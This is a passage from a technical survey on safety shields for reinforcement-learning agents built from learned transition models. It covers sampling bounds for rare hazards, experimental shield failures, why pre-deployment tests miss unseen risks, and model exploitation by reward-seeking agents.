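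An engineer can choose $p_{\min}$ according to how much risk would matter. In the example with 200 crossings and a limit of 5%, a fall with probability below 0.00025 per crossing could not exceed the limit by itself, so the engineer can set $p_{\min}$ to that value whether or not rarer falls exist. This takes about 12,000 crossings without a fall, the same number as the upper bound required, because the calculation is effectively the same. This method does not work for a shield with no risk limit or no finite horizon, which has no such tolerance.

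### What it is worth to know the possible outcomes

Ashok and colleagues measured how much harder the problem is when the outcomes are unknown. They work in statistical model checking, which estimates a probability by simulating a system many times. Their program learns an MDP from simulations and computes an interval for the best achievable probability of reaching a goal.

In one of their examples, an action has led to the goal once and to a dead end four times. With an error chance of 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.48 for five observations. The lower bound is $0.8-0.48=0.32$ for the dead end and zero for the goal, so the chance of reaching the goal is at most 0.68. The remaining 0.68 of the probability is unaccounted for, so the program has to assume the best case for the upper end of its interval and the worst case for the lower end.

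Two versions of the program ran on 16 models for 30 minutes each. One was given only $p_{\min}$, and the other was also given the number of different outcomes each action has, so it could detect when it had observed them all. The table shows the width of the interval for some of the models. A width of 1 means the program has learned nothing about the answer.

| Model | States | Number of outcomes known | Only $p_{\min}$ known |
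|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.171 |
| philosophers-3 | 956 | 0 | 1 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0 | 0.867 |
| pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 |

When the number of outcomes was known, the width was below 0.01 in 15 of the 16 models. When only $p_{\min}$ was known, the width was below 0.1 in six models and stayed at 1 in five. Kueffner and colleagues later found that the original program did not divide the error chance properly, so the published widths may be somewhat too small, but this is unlikely to explain differences of this size.

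The main reason for the gap is the missed-event formula. When a simulation keeps looping, the program has to determine whether there is a way out. If it is given the number of outcomes for each action, it can do this as soon as it has seen them all. Otherwise it has to try every action in the loop $\ln\delta/\ln(1-p_{\min})$ times, where $\delta$ is a small share of the total error chance. With $p_{\min}=0.01$, 1,000 state-action pairs and a total error chance of 0.05, the method gives each transition a share of 0.0000005, which requires 1,444 tries. The program also halves the error chance each time it recalculates its answer, so by the tenth round it needs 2,134 tries.

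Knowing that a bridge crossing has two possible outcomes keeps people from treating a fall as impossible. It does not lower the upper bound on the probability of a fall, which is still 2.95% after 100 crossings without one.

Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to long-run average reward in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*. They call the question of when one has observed all successors "fundamental", because the theorem that relates errors in the probabilities to errors in the average requires a perfectly learned graph. Their method needs only $p_{\min}$, but Kueffner and colleagues found the mistake about repeated checks in its proof and five others.

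### Later savings

Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 134, from 61,140 to 455. For each of nine problems, they ran the older method on a fixed set of samples, then looked for the smallest part of that set from which their own method gave an equally narrow interval. The smallest reduction was twofold, and six of the nine problems had a reduction of more than tenfold.

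Most of this came from knowing the transition graph. If an action has only one possible outcome, its probability is 1 and needs no data. If an action has two possible outcomes, only one probability needs to be estimated. If every route from a state ends at the goal, or none does, the probabilities along the way don't matter. In the example of the bridge and the detour, an engineer who knows the graph could assign the whole allowed chance of error to the bridge.

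Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a better interval saved only a factor of about 1.3 on average. This is far smaller than the factor of 100 for the bridge because the comparison assumed the worst case, an outcome that occurs half the time, where Hoeffding's inequality is nearly as good as any other method. The better interval matters most for rare outcomes, so the average understates its value for hidden hazards.

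Kueffner and colleagues improved on this in 2026. They ran 20 methods on a set of standard models and recorded how many samples each needed to reach the same precision. The corrected version of Ashok and colleagues' method needed, on average, 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while the best new method needed 1.3 times as many. The new method bounds the final answer directly instead of first bounding each transition, and it concentrates its simulations on the states that most affect the answer.

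These savings mostly benefit people who already know the possible outcomes. Both papers assume a known graph for their main results, and someone without one has to run the $p_{\min}$ test first. Better statistics can reduce unnecessary observations in that step, but ruling out a hazard of probability 0.01 with a 5% chance of error still takes at least 299 observations, because the missed-event formula gives an exact probability that can't be tightened.

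### Estimating the probability of everything unseen

There is a well-known method for estimating how much probability belongs to outcomes that have never occurred. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it during their cryptographic work in the Second World War, as Skorski (2021) recounts in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*. The estimate is the number of outcomes seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations:

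$$\hat M=\frac{\text{number of outcomes seen exactly once}}{n}.$$

The idea is that outcomes seen once are about as rare as many of those never seen. If 10,000 trips produced 40 kinds of incident that each occurred only once, an estimated 0.4% of future trips will involve a kind of incident not yet in the log. The estimate could be a useful warning about a whole log because it doesn't require a list of what might go wrong.

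The Good-Turing estimate is nearly useless for a single action with few outcomes. If all 100 crossings in a log reached the far bank, no outcome occurred exactly once, so the estimated probability of an unseen outcome is zero, although the true probability is 0.01.

The estimate is still nearly right when averaged over many logs, which makes the failure easy to miss. In 37% of logs there are no falls, and the estimate is 0 when it should be 0.01. In another 37% there is exactly one fall, and the estimate is 0.01 when it should be 0, because the fall is no longer unseen. These two errors almost cancel across logs, but an engineer with only one log can't average them out.

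More theory does not make the method work here. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator of the unseen probability is accurate in relative terms for every distribution, even with unlimited data. The Good-Turing estimate is accurate in this sense only under assumptions about how the probabilities of rare outcomes decrease. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses a guarantee that holds for all distributions. It states that the unseen probability deviates from its average by more than $\varepsilon$ in one direction with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$. For 100 observations and an error chance of 5%, that allows a deviation of 17 percentage points, much more than the exact bound of 2.95% for a clean record.

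### When the crossings are not independent

Every count so far assumes that crossings are independent. Suppose instead that the bridge is icy on 10% of days, and that the robot falls on 10% of crossings on icy days and never falls on other days. The average risk is still 0.01.

If the robot crosses 30 times a day for ten days, it makes 300 crossings, one more than the formula asks for. But the chance that the log contains no falls is

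$$\big(0.9+0.1\times0.9^{30}\big)^{10}\approx0.37,$$

because the ten days may all have been free of ice. In 300 independent crossings it would be 0.05. The number of days matters here more than the number of crossings. It takes 30 days and 900 crossings to bring the chance of a clean log down to 5% at this pace.

The problem is worse for data recorded many times a second. An hour of video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 frames, but if the robot crossed the bridge once in that hour, the video provides only one trial of the crossing.

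This difficulty disappears in a correctly specified MDP. Kueffner and colleagues explain that successive outcomes of the same state-action pair are independent draws, even though the steps along a run depend on each other and the program chooses its actions based on earlier results. The icy bridge model is not correctly specified, because its state leaves out the ice. If the state included ice, crossing the bridge when dry and crossing it when icy would be separate state-action pairs, and 300 crossings on dry days would leave the icy pair with zero observations.

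If the missing variable is unknown, one could space the trials far enough apart for the conditions to change between them. Some methods for long runs similarly rely on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps after which a system's current state barely depends on where it started. Ashok and colleagues object that the mixing time is at least as hard to calculate as the probability one wants to know.

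### When no state occurs twice

A robot with a continuous position and speed will never be in exactly the same state twice, so every state-action pair has a count of zero or one. After a single clean trial, the exact upper bound on the probability of a hazard is 95%, which would block almost every action.

Dividing each variable into bands restores the counts but takes a lot of data. Six variables with ten bands each give a million combinations. If an error chance of 0.05 is split evenly among them, the missed-event formula requires 3,354 clean trials in each combination to rule out a risk of 0.005. That is 3.4 billion trials for one action, and they can still miss a hazard that affects only part of a band. Kueffner and colleagues note that widening the probability ranges can allow for the error from such a division, but someone first has to know how large that error may be.

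The alternative is to assume that the risk changes gradually. Suppose the risk of a fall changes by at most $L$ per degree of temperature, and the log contains $n$ clean crossings, all within $r$ degrees of today's temperature. If today's risk is $p$, each of those crossings had a risk of at least $p-Lr$. The chance that they were all clean is then at most $(1-p+Lr)^n$, which gives the bound

$$p\le 1-\delta^{1/n}+Lr.$$

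With $L=0.002$ and $r=1$, the first part has to fall to 0.003, which takes 998 crossings instead of 598. If the nearest data are 2.5 degrees away, $Lr$ alone is 0.005, so no number of crossings is enough.

The assumption plays the same role as $p_{\min}$ and fails in a similar way. Ice forms at a particular temperature, so the risk may jump from 0.001 to 0.10 within a fraction of a degree. With $L=0.002$, a thousand clean crossings just above freezing would be enough to certify the bridge as safe just below freezing. Data from above freezing cannot reveal that $L$ is too small, because the risk does change gradually there.

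Gaussian processes make the same kind of assumption through a prior, a probability distribution over functions that typically favours those that vary slowly. The prior determines how quickly the model's uncertainty shrinks near the recorded points. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that the guarantees of a reinforcement learning method built on Gaussian processes depend on the prior. A neural world model also extends what it learns to nearby states, but usually without any stated limit on how fast the risk can change. Without such a limit, there is no value of $L$ to put into the bound, so a count of clean crossings nearby does not give an upper bound on the risk.

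## Recorded failures of shields computed from learned models

Several research groups have computed shields from learned models and counted the violations that followed. They worked almost entirely in simulators and games, and none has traced a real-world accident to a missing or underweighted transition. That is only weak evidence that such accidents don't happen, because tracing one requires the outcome's true probability, which the operator of a real system rarely knows. Researchers who write their own simulator know this probability, but most of them counted violations without working out which error in the model caused each one.

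### Point estimates compared with the true model

The cleanest experiment is by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, who computed shields for the same environments from four different models:

- the true model
- point estimates
- ranges of probabilities, with the transition graph known
- ranges of probabilities, with the graph unknown and an assumed minimum probability

A simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples of every state-action pair, so no pair was missing from the data, as can happen when careful operators collect it. The shields for the point estimates and the true model were built the same way, so any difference in safety between them should come from sampling error.

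At small and moderate sample sizes, the shield built from point estimates frequently missed the required safety level, often while the agent earned a high reward. The shields built from ranges met the requirement whenever there was enough data to build them. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

The paper plots these results without tabulating them and doesn't report how many failures involved a missing transition. The environments' true probabilities, listed in its appendix, give a rough idea. In a gridworld with bombs, the agent's intended move succeeds 90% of the time, and each of the four other moves happens instead with probability 0.025. In a media streaming task, a "danger level" moves up or down at random, and its rarest change has probability 0.1. The ghost in Pacman moves towards the player with probability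 0.4 and otherwise picks one of its remaining moves. If there are three, each has probability 0.2. The table shows the probability that such an outcome never appears among the samples of one state-action pair.

| Samples per pair | Slip in the gridworld (0.025) | Rarest danger change (0.1) | Ghost's rarer moves (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 35% | 11% |
| 50 | 28% | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
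| 500 | 0.0003% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The gridworld has at most 4,500 possible slips. With 100 samples per state-action pair, about 360 of them would be missing from the model, and with 500 samples probably none would be. In ordinary Pacman, almost no transitions are missing by 100 samples. If the shield failed in ordinary Pacman with more than 100 samples, the cause must be transition probabilities that were positive but wrong.

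Estimates of a transition's probability can remain too low even after many samples. With 1,000 samples, the estimated probability of a gridworld slip still has a standard error of about a fifth of its value, and roughly half of these estimates are too low. An agent that takes as much risk as the model permits will exceed the true limit whenever the model's estimate of the overall risk is even slightly too low.

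Slippery Pacman is probably the exception. The probability of a specific slip direction occurring with a specific ghost move is around 0.01 or less, so at 500 samples per pair, hundreds of these combinations would probably still be missing.

Missing transitions seem to matter with tens of samples, while misjudged probabilities probably dominate with hundreds. The numbers are not enough to attribute the failures in every environment to a single cause.

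The original media streaming task is a useful check because a violation of its safety rule could not come from a badly estimated probability. The rule only limits how often the agent uses a "fast" action, and the count goes up by exactly one with each use, so ten samples are enough to learn this as well as ten million would.

The experiment is firm evidence that point estimates cause violations. It doesn't show how many of those violations a complete transition graph would have prevented, because using ranges protects against both missing and misjudged transitions, and none of the four models corrected only one of the two.

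Its safety measurements are also coarse. Each one used 15 episodes, and the researchers repeated the training three times, for 45 episodes in total. In ordinary Pacman the ghost may catch the player in at most 5% of episodes, so a single capture in 15 puts the measured rate over the limit. A policy exactly at the limit would fail such a measurement 54% of the time, and a policy with twice the permitted risk would pass 21% of the time. Pooling all 45 episodes only reduces these figures to 39% and 16%.

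The strictest version of the gridworld requires 99% safety. Even 45 episodes without a failure would leave a 95% upper bound of 6.4% on the risk, more than six times the 1% limit. Repeated failures across many sample sizes are still convincing, since chance alone would affect all four shields. But the episodes are too few to show that the range-based shields meet the 99% requirement, so that claim depends on their proof.

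### Violations when every transition is known

Brorholt and colleagues gave their shields the complete transition graph and kept every probability in the model above zero, so no transition could be missing. Their agents still reached unsafe states, which shows that shields can fail for other reasons.

The agent collected the data while learning, and the program updated the model and the shield every 1,000 episodes. After training, a model checker calculated the exact probability that the final policy would produce an unsafe episode. The results are averages over 100 training runs, so they are far more precise than counts from a few episodes.

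With the default limit of 5% over 100 steps, the final policies were unsafe in 0% to 4.4% of episodes in four of the five environments. They were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes in the fifth, which simulates an aircraft that has to avoid another plane whose altitude changes at random.

The researchers attribute the failure to too much caution about rarely tried routes, which is nearly the opposite of missing a hazard. The agent finds a mediocre route early and uses it often, so the model's ranges for that route become narrow. Rarely tried alternatives keep wide ranges, and a cautious shield evaluates each one by its worst case. The shield then keeps the agent on the familiar route even if a safer one exists.

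The same thing can happen at the river. Suppose the log has 1,000 bridge crossings with ten falls, and 50 uses of the detour with no accidents. The 95% upper bounds on the risk are 1.7% for the bridge and 5.8% for the detour. Both exceed the 0.5% limit, so the shield falls back on the action that looks safest, the bridge.

In the aircraft environment, the shield mostly used its fallback rule, which allows any action whose estimated safety is within one percentage point of the best available, even if it exceeds the 5% limit. Updating the shield more often made the final policy less safe, with 12.9% of episodes unsafe when updates came every 250 episodes and 7.0% when they came every 2,000. This fits the explanation, since an early update relies on less exploration.

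The horizon made almost no difference for the aircraft, whose episodes last only 20 steps, but it mattered a lot in two other environments. The table shows the percentage of unsafe episodes under the final policy.

| Horizon in steps | Aircraft | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.2% | 40.1% | 47.1% |
| 25 | 8.3% | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| 75 | 8.3% | 40.1% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 8.3% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
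| 200 | 8.3% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a higher-reward, risky one, and can't switch afterward. With a horizon of 75 steps or less, the shield allowed the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps, it blocked that road, and no episodes were unsafe. A shield with exact probabilities and a horizon of 75 should also allow the risky road, because the danger lies beyond its horizon.

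This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a risk at every step. A constant risk over the 100 steps would have to be about 0.5% per step to total 40.1%. A shield looking 12 steps ahead would then already calculate a risk of 6% and block the road. Most of the danger must therefore come in the last quarter of the road, when the agent can no longer choose the other road.

In gravity, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well and must avoid crashing into it. The violation rate was 47.1% with a horizon of six steps, but it fell gradually as the horizon grew, until nearly all of the violations were gone. The six-step result alone could therefore be mistaken for an effect of errors in the learned probabilities.

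The point estimates in this study don't test the bridge error either, because the researchers set the estimator to add nine imaginary observations to every possible outcome. After 100 safe crossings, the estimated chance of a fall would be 9/118, or 7.6%, and the shield would block the bridge. In an environment where the agent has to get past a predator, the agent with this estimator hardly left its starting area.

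### Shields learned by merging states

When the transition graph is not known in advance, the learned model can miss a transition, but the cause of a violation is harder to identify. Tappler and colleagues tested shields built with the merging algorithm IOALERGIA in 24 gridworlds (three layouts in eight sizes each). Slippery tiles could push the agent off course, in some places into a pit. Each experiment ran 30 times, with 30,000 training episodes per run and a new model and shield after every 1,000 episodes.

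The shields helped most in the larger "zigzag" worlds, where the direct route runs over slippery tiles beside pits. In the fourth-smallest of these, agents with a shield began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and agents without one needed about twice as many. In the two largest, agents without a shield failed to reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes.

Even with a shield, the number of violations in the largest zigzag world varied widely between repetitions until the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suggest that some of the learned models may not have contained enough safety-relevant information, and they leave the question to future work. They did not compare the learned models with the true model or run a shield computed from it.

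The shield's rule is another possible cause. It allows any action that is at least 95% as safe as the safest one available, so even with a perfect model it can permit a risk of nearly 5% at each decision. A long route beside pits involves many such decisions, and twenty independent risks of 5% give a 64% chance of harm.

The "walls" layout gives some support to both explanations. Its slippery tiles lie further from the best route, and the violations varied less. Tappler and colleagues note that the model's probabilities don't need to be as accurate in this layout. But the agent also faces fewer decisions in which the rule would tolerate a risk.

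In the study's three smallest walls worlds, the learned models had slightly more states than the world had tiles, although merging is meant to make the model smaller. The labels made different tiles look the same, so the algorithm needed extra states to tell them apart by their histories. Extra states split the same data into smaller counts, which makes it more likely that a rare slip goes unrecorded in some state. The study did not test whether this happened in the largest zigzag world.

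### Shields that assume a deterministic environment

Waga and colleagues also learn a model by merging states, but theirs has no probabilities. They assume that the agent's action and the environment's response together determine what happens. In the water tank, for example, the response is the inflow and outflow during that step. The shield blocks an action if any recorded response to it could lead to harm.

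In such a model, a response missing from the log corresponds to a missing transition, because the shield treats its result as safe. Underweighting has no effect on this shield, or on any other that forbids all risk.

The experiments compared training with and without the shield on seven tasks, with 30 runs of each. The table gives the average number of training episodes with a violation.

| Task | Without a shield | With the learned shield | Reduction |
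|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,723 | 38 | 99.6% |
| Water tank | 1,884 | 177 | 91% |
| Car racing | 180 | 42 | 77% |
| Cliff walk | 1,493 | 478 | 68% |
| Sidewalk | 374 | 273 | 27% |
| Two robots on a grid | 6,996 | 5,623 | 20% |
| Self-driving car | 6,403 | 5,662 | 12% |

The paper does not break down the remaining violations by cause. Some were unavoidable, because the shield starts with no data and learns that an action is dangerous only after the agent has come to harm. Those violations came from gaps in the model where the action had not yet been tried.

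Unrecorded responses are a plausible cause of failure in the task with two robots, where the other robot moves at random. The log may contain an action followed by several of the other robot's harmless moves but not by the move that causes a collision. Unrecorded responses are a less likely cause in the water tank, where an open valve has only four possible responses, each with probability 0.25. Using the valve ten times in the same state reveals all four about 78% of the time.

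The self-driving car had the smallest reduction although no other vehicle was involved, so its violations need a different explanation. The shield received the car's position only as a 60-by-60-pixel square, while the car moved 30 pixels per step. Two positions in the same square can therefore be at different distances from a wall. This may have led the algorithm to merge situations it should have kept apart, though the researchers did not test that.

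A shield can avoid having to learn a random accident, as in the taxi task. The taxi sometimes breaks down when it hits a wall, and each hit makes a breakdown more likely at the next one. The researchers counted breakdowns as violations but set the shield to prevent every hit. Driving into a wall always causes a hit, so one example is enough to block that action, whether or not the taxi broke down.

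Fewer unsafe episodes during training did not always mean a safer agent in testing. In the task with two robots, agents trained with the shield were safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for agents trained without one. Waga and colleagues think the shield probably blocked useful exploration by treating some harmless actions as dangerous.

### Shields that use neural world models

In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) introduced latent shielding, which estimates risk from imagined rollouts, as Goodall and Belardinelli's later shield does. They compared latent shielding with an unshielded agent and with a shield that looks ahead in the real simulator.

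In a gridworld with a fixed layout, the agent with the latent shield entered unsafe squares 0.30 times per test episode, compared with 2.25 times without a shield. When the layout changed between episodes, it entered them 4.5 times with the latent shield and 33.7 times without one. With a shield that used the real simulator, the agent entered no unsafe squares in either case.

Every move in this gridworld has only one possible outcome, so none of these violations can come from a rare outcome missing from the data. The comparison suggests that the world model predicted some moves wrongly, especially in unfamiliar layouts, but doesn't prove it, because the two shields also searched for dangerous futures in different ways. He and colleagues say only that safety depends on how accurately the model captures the real dynamics, and they do not trace individual violations to model errors.

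In a second task, which does involve chance, a car has to stop close to the edge of a cliff, and at each step its controls may stick and repeat the previous action. When they stuck half the time, the latent shield allowed 0.18 violations per episode and the shield with the real simulator allowed 0.22. Since the shield with the real simulator did no better, there is little reason to attribute the violations to the learned model.

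He and colleagues also noticed that the agent protected by the real simulator had learned a worse world model, judging by its predicted images for one sequence of ten moves. They suggest that unsafe states may have been hard for it to represent because it never entered any. The comparison is small and informal, but the result is what one would expect if a good shield keeps dangerous transitions out of the training data.

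Seo and colleagues attribute failures more directly to the world model. In their car example, the model predicted that the car would jump to safety instead of entering a forbidden region. The safety filter rates a situation by the worst moment on the predicted path, so one predicted failure would be enough to block the action, but the jump left no failure on the path. They conclude that such filters cannot prevent unseen failures and may miss even known ones.

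The cause in this example was an action nobody had tried. The paper describes a similar problem for a robot arm playing Jenga, where most of the ways the tower can fall never occur during training. Both examples differ from the bridge case, in which the robot tried an action many times without seeing its rare bad outcome.

A filter can also fail when the data do contain the hazard. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines cases in which a safe and an unsafe state have the same internal code, as with the icy bridge. It proves a minimum share of safe transitions that such a filter must refuse to avoid accepting any unsafe transition in the data. Of the three designs tested, the one with a separate encoder for safety refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. The measure depends on labelled examples of unsafe transitions, so it would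 not reflect a hazard that never occurred in the data.

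## Why tests before deployment miss these permissions

A team that has computed a shield from 100 safe crossings will normally test it before using it. The team doesn't know that the true risk of a fall is 0.01. It has only the log, the learned model and whatever trial crossings it can run, and most of the usual checks on these would indicate that the bridge is safe.

### Proof against the learned model

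The strictest check is formal verification. A program called a model checker takes the shield and a model of the environment, and either proves that the shield keeps the risk within the limit or finds an action that exceeds the limit. For the bridge, the model checker repeats the risk calculation on the learned probabilities, which leave out falls, so it gets zero and confirms the permission. The proof is valid for the learned model, but it doesn't cover the real bridge, where falls are possible.

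More sophisticated shields have the same weakness if their models rule out the fall. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield admits is safe under the worst probabilities within the learned ranges. This guarantee applies to the real environment only if the true probabilities lie within those ranges. In the interval model of Galesloot and colleagues, transitions that don't exist have a probability of exactly zero, and all others have a range of probabilities. If an engineer wrongly classes the fall as nonexistent, the worst case in the model is still a safe crossing.

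Simulating the learned model doesn't reveal the risk either. A million simulated crossings would contain no falls, and the exact upper bound on the risk would be 0.000003. Budde and colleagues correctly class this kind of bound as sound, but it applies only to the risk in the learned model. Simulating more crossings would lower the bound without adding any information about the bridge.

Verification is still worth doing because it catches mistakes in the shield's code, such as a horizon that is one step too short. A second team would need its own data to catch the missing fall. With 100 new crossings, the team would have a 63% chance of recording a fall.

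### Prediction error on held-out data

Teams usually train a model on part of the data and measure its predictions on the rest. If the log contains no falls, the held-out part contains none either.

A common measure is the log loss, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Its unit is the nat. For a crossing that ends safely, the losses are

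$$-\ln 0.99\approx 0.01005\ \text{(true model)},\qquad -\ln 1=0\ \text{(model without the fall)}.$$

The wrong model therefore scores better by about 0.01 nats per crossing. Over 100 test crossings the difference adds up to 1.005 nats, so the clean test set is $e^{1.005}\approx2.7$ times as probable under the wrong model as under the true one. A team that chose between the models by held-out loss would choose the one without the fall.

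A fresh test set of 100 crossings has a 63% chance of containing at least one fall. Whether the team then notices the error depends on the measure it uses. In the table, the squared error compares the predicted probability of a fall with 1 if the robot fell and 0 if it did not.

| Measure on 100 test crossings | True model, no falls | Model without the fall, no falls | True model, one fall | Model without the fall, one fall |
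|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong guesses | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Mean squared error | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| Log loss (nats) | 0.0101 | 0 | 0.0560 | infinite |

Both models have the same error rate because both predict that the robot will reach the far bank. Their squared errors differ by 0.0001, which is easy to overlook. Only the log loss reveals the missing fall, and programmers often set a minimum probability to avoid infinite losses. With a minimum of one in a million, the loss on a fall is 13.8 nats for the wrong model and 4.6 for the true one. That gap is obvious in a test of the bridge alone, but in a test set of a million steps with 50 crossings and one fall, it raises the wrong model's average loss by only about 0.000009 nats per step.

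A model with a low average error can still be wrong about particular actions. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) compared five sizes of a world model called TD-MPC2 on a simulated running robot. All five had small errors in predicted reward, between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model had almost the lowest reward error, but it was the worst at predicting how actions would change the robot's motion, and the robot performed badly when it planned with that model. Results from five related models on one task are weak evidence of a general pattern, but they show that the usual score can miss a serious error.

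### Trial runs

Trial runs put the shielded agent on the real bridge, so they can reveal a fall that the model lacks. But a trial of 100 crossings has a 37% chance of including no falls, the same as the log, so about 13% of teams would see no falls in either. Their 200 crossings without a fall would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the risk, three times the shield's limit.

A trial also becomes less informative if the team uses it to choose between candidates. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained game-playing agents inside a learned model and used real games to pick the best version. One version won 45% of the selection games but only 34% of 300 games set aside for the final test. A team that tries several shields and keeps the one with the fewest falls in its trial will likewise tend to overestimate that shield's safety.

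For rare accidents, trials of any realistic length are too short. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the missed-event formula to autonomous cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

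without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries are common enough that a few million miles would do. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the smaller figure. Most of this evidence comes from carrying passengers, and Waymo calls it "retrospective validation". The evidence is strong for less rare events. Waymo's taxis had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The evidence is weak for conditions outside those areas, such as snow,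 since Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall.

### Many permissions at once

A test that is adequate for one action can be inadequate for a whole shield. Suppose 50 actions each have an independent hazard of probability 0.01, and the team allows an action once it has 300 clean trials and no recorded accident. The chance that a given hazard stays unseen is $0.99^{300}\approx0.049$. The chance that at least one of the 50 does is

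$$1-(1-0.049)^{50}\approx 0.92.$$

On average, the shield permits 2.45 of the hazardous actions. Each permission meets a 95% standard by itself, but there is a 92% chance that the shield contains at least one unsafe permission.

In its first 300 trials of every action, the team would find 47 or 48 of the 50 hazards and block those actions. This would give the team the opposite impression, because finding 95% of the hazards looks like thorough testing, and in a sense it is.

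A spot check of the finished shield would probably miss the remaining unsafe actions. Suppose there are another 950 actions with no hazard. The shield then allows about 952 actions, of which two or three are unsafe. If an auditor picks 100 of the permitted actions at random, the sample has only about a 23% chance of including an unsafe one. Even then, the auditor would have to try that action often enough to see the accident.

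Running 685 trials of each action instead of 300 lowers the chance of missing at least one of the 50 hazards to 5%, provided that each hazard has a probability of at least 0.01.

### What the agent does with a permission

Even two or three unsafe permissions among 952 matter when an agent seeks the highest reward, because dangerous actions are often shortcuts. They would matter little if the agent chose its actions at random.

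In the earlier example, the old policy crossed the bridge on 1% of trips and the new one crossed it on every trip, so falls became 100 times as frequent. Any test that weights actions by their frequency in the log will underestimate the future accident rate by a factor of 100.

Researchers call the general problem model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes how an agent that optimises its behaviour inside an imperfect model can find transitions the model gets wrong and use them to get high returns that do not carry over to the real environment.

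*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the true model ranks them the other way round. In the bridge example, suppose a safe arrival is worth 10 points, the detour loses 0.05 points for the extra time, and a fall earns nothing. Crossing the bridge is then truly worth 9.9 points and the detour 9.95. In the model without the fall, crossing is worth 10 points, so it ranks above the detour.

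The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable, even when the learned model has low prediction error. If the agent can vary the probabilities of its actions at least slightly in every direction, then a learned model either ranks all of the agent's policies as the true model does or reverses the order of at least one pair. The proof excludes models in which every policy is worth the same.

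It does limit the size of the reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let $d$ be the largest one-step error, as in the simulation lemma. The two models cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/d}}{2}.$$

With the bridge's error of 0.01 and $\varepsilon=1$, the reward for one perfect step, this gives a horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of 100 steps would require $d$ to be about 0.0001. The theorem proves that reversals exist, but training may not find them, and many will be too small to matter.

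Kieto measured exploitation in a battle game with ten heroes, five on each side. The agent practised only inside a learned model of the game, and Kieto then tested it in the real one. In two training runs, the agent's wins in the real game repeatedly rose to about 30 in 60 games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. None of the quantities measured inside the model followed the decline, with correlations of at most 0.37 in absolute value. Kills and deaths in the real games followed it closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82.

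In this case the agent had learned to stop fighting because the model rewarded safe behaviour too much, so exploiting a model's errors doesn't always lead to more danger. A later measurement is closer to the bridge example. The improved model predicted 42% as many hero deaths as occurred, and the agent trained in it lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. Kieto suggests that the agent took too many risks because heroes survived fights in the model that would have killed them in the real game. That explanation is plausible but untested, and an earlier version of the agent had already played in much the same style.

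The same experiment shows why held-out data from the original log can mislead. The first model predicted the right number of destroyed towers on the kind of games it had learned from, but 1.79 times the real number on games played by the final agent. After 200 steps, its errors in hero and tower health were larger than if it had predicted no change. Continued training on the agents' own recent games reduced the tower prediction to 1.16 times the real number. When Kieto trained agents in the same way in each model, those trained in the improved model won 58.2% of real games, compared with 49.0% for the others.

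Exploitation can be mild. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which a robot swings itself upright. The method plans a few steps ahead and replans at every step, which limits how much errors can build up. But the comparison used 30 test episodes, and a hazard that occurs in 1% of episodes would be absent from all 30 about 74% of the time.

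### Disagreement and distance from the data

Some checks are meant to find the parts of a model that should be trusted less. The most common one measures disagreement among several predictors (an ensemble). *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which each network trains on its own random resample of the data.

In the bridge example, each model could estimate risk simply by counting the falls in its resample of the log. If the log contains 100 safe crossings, no resample contains a fall, so every model estimates zero risk and the models agree. The same would happen with five safe crossings. If one of the 100 crossings is a fall, about 37% of the resamples omit it and the rest include it at least once, so the estimates range from zero to several percent. The ensemble therefore gives a warning only when the log contains a fall, and in that case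 the shield already blocks the bridge.

Neural networks start from different random weights, so they may disagree even about clean data. But the method aims for them to converge to identical predictions wherever the data provide enough support (*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), which includes a well-recorded crossing.

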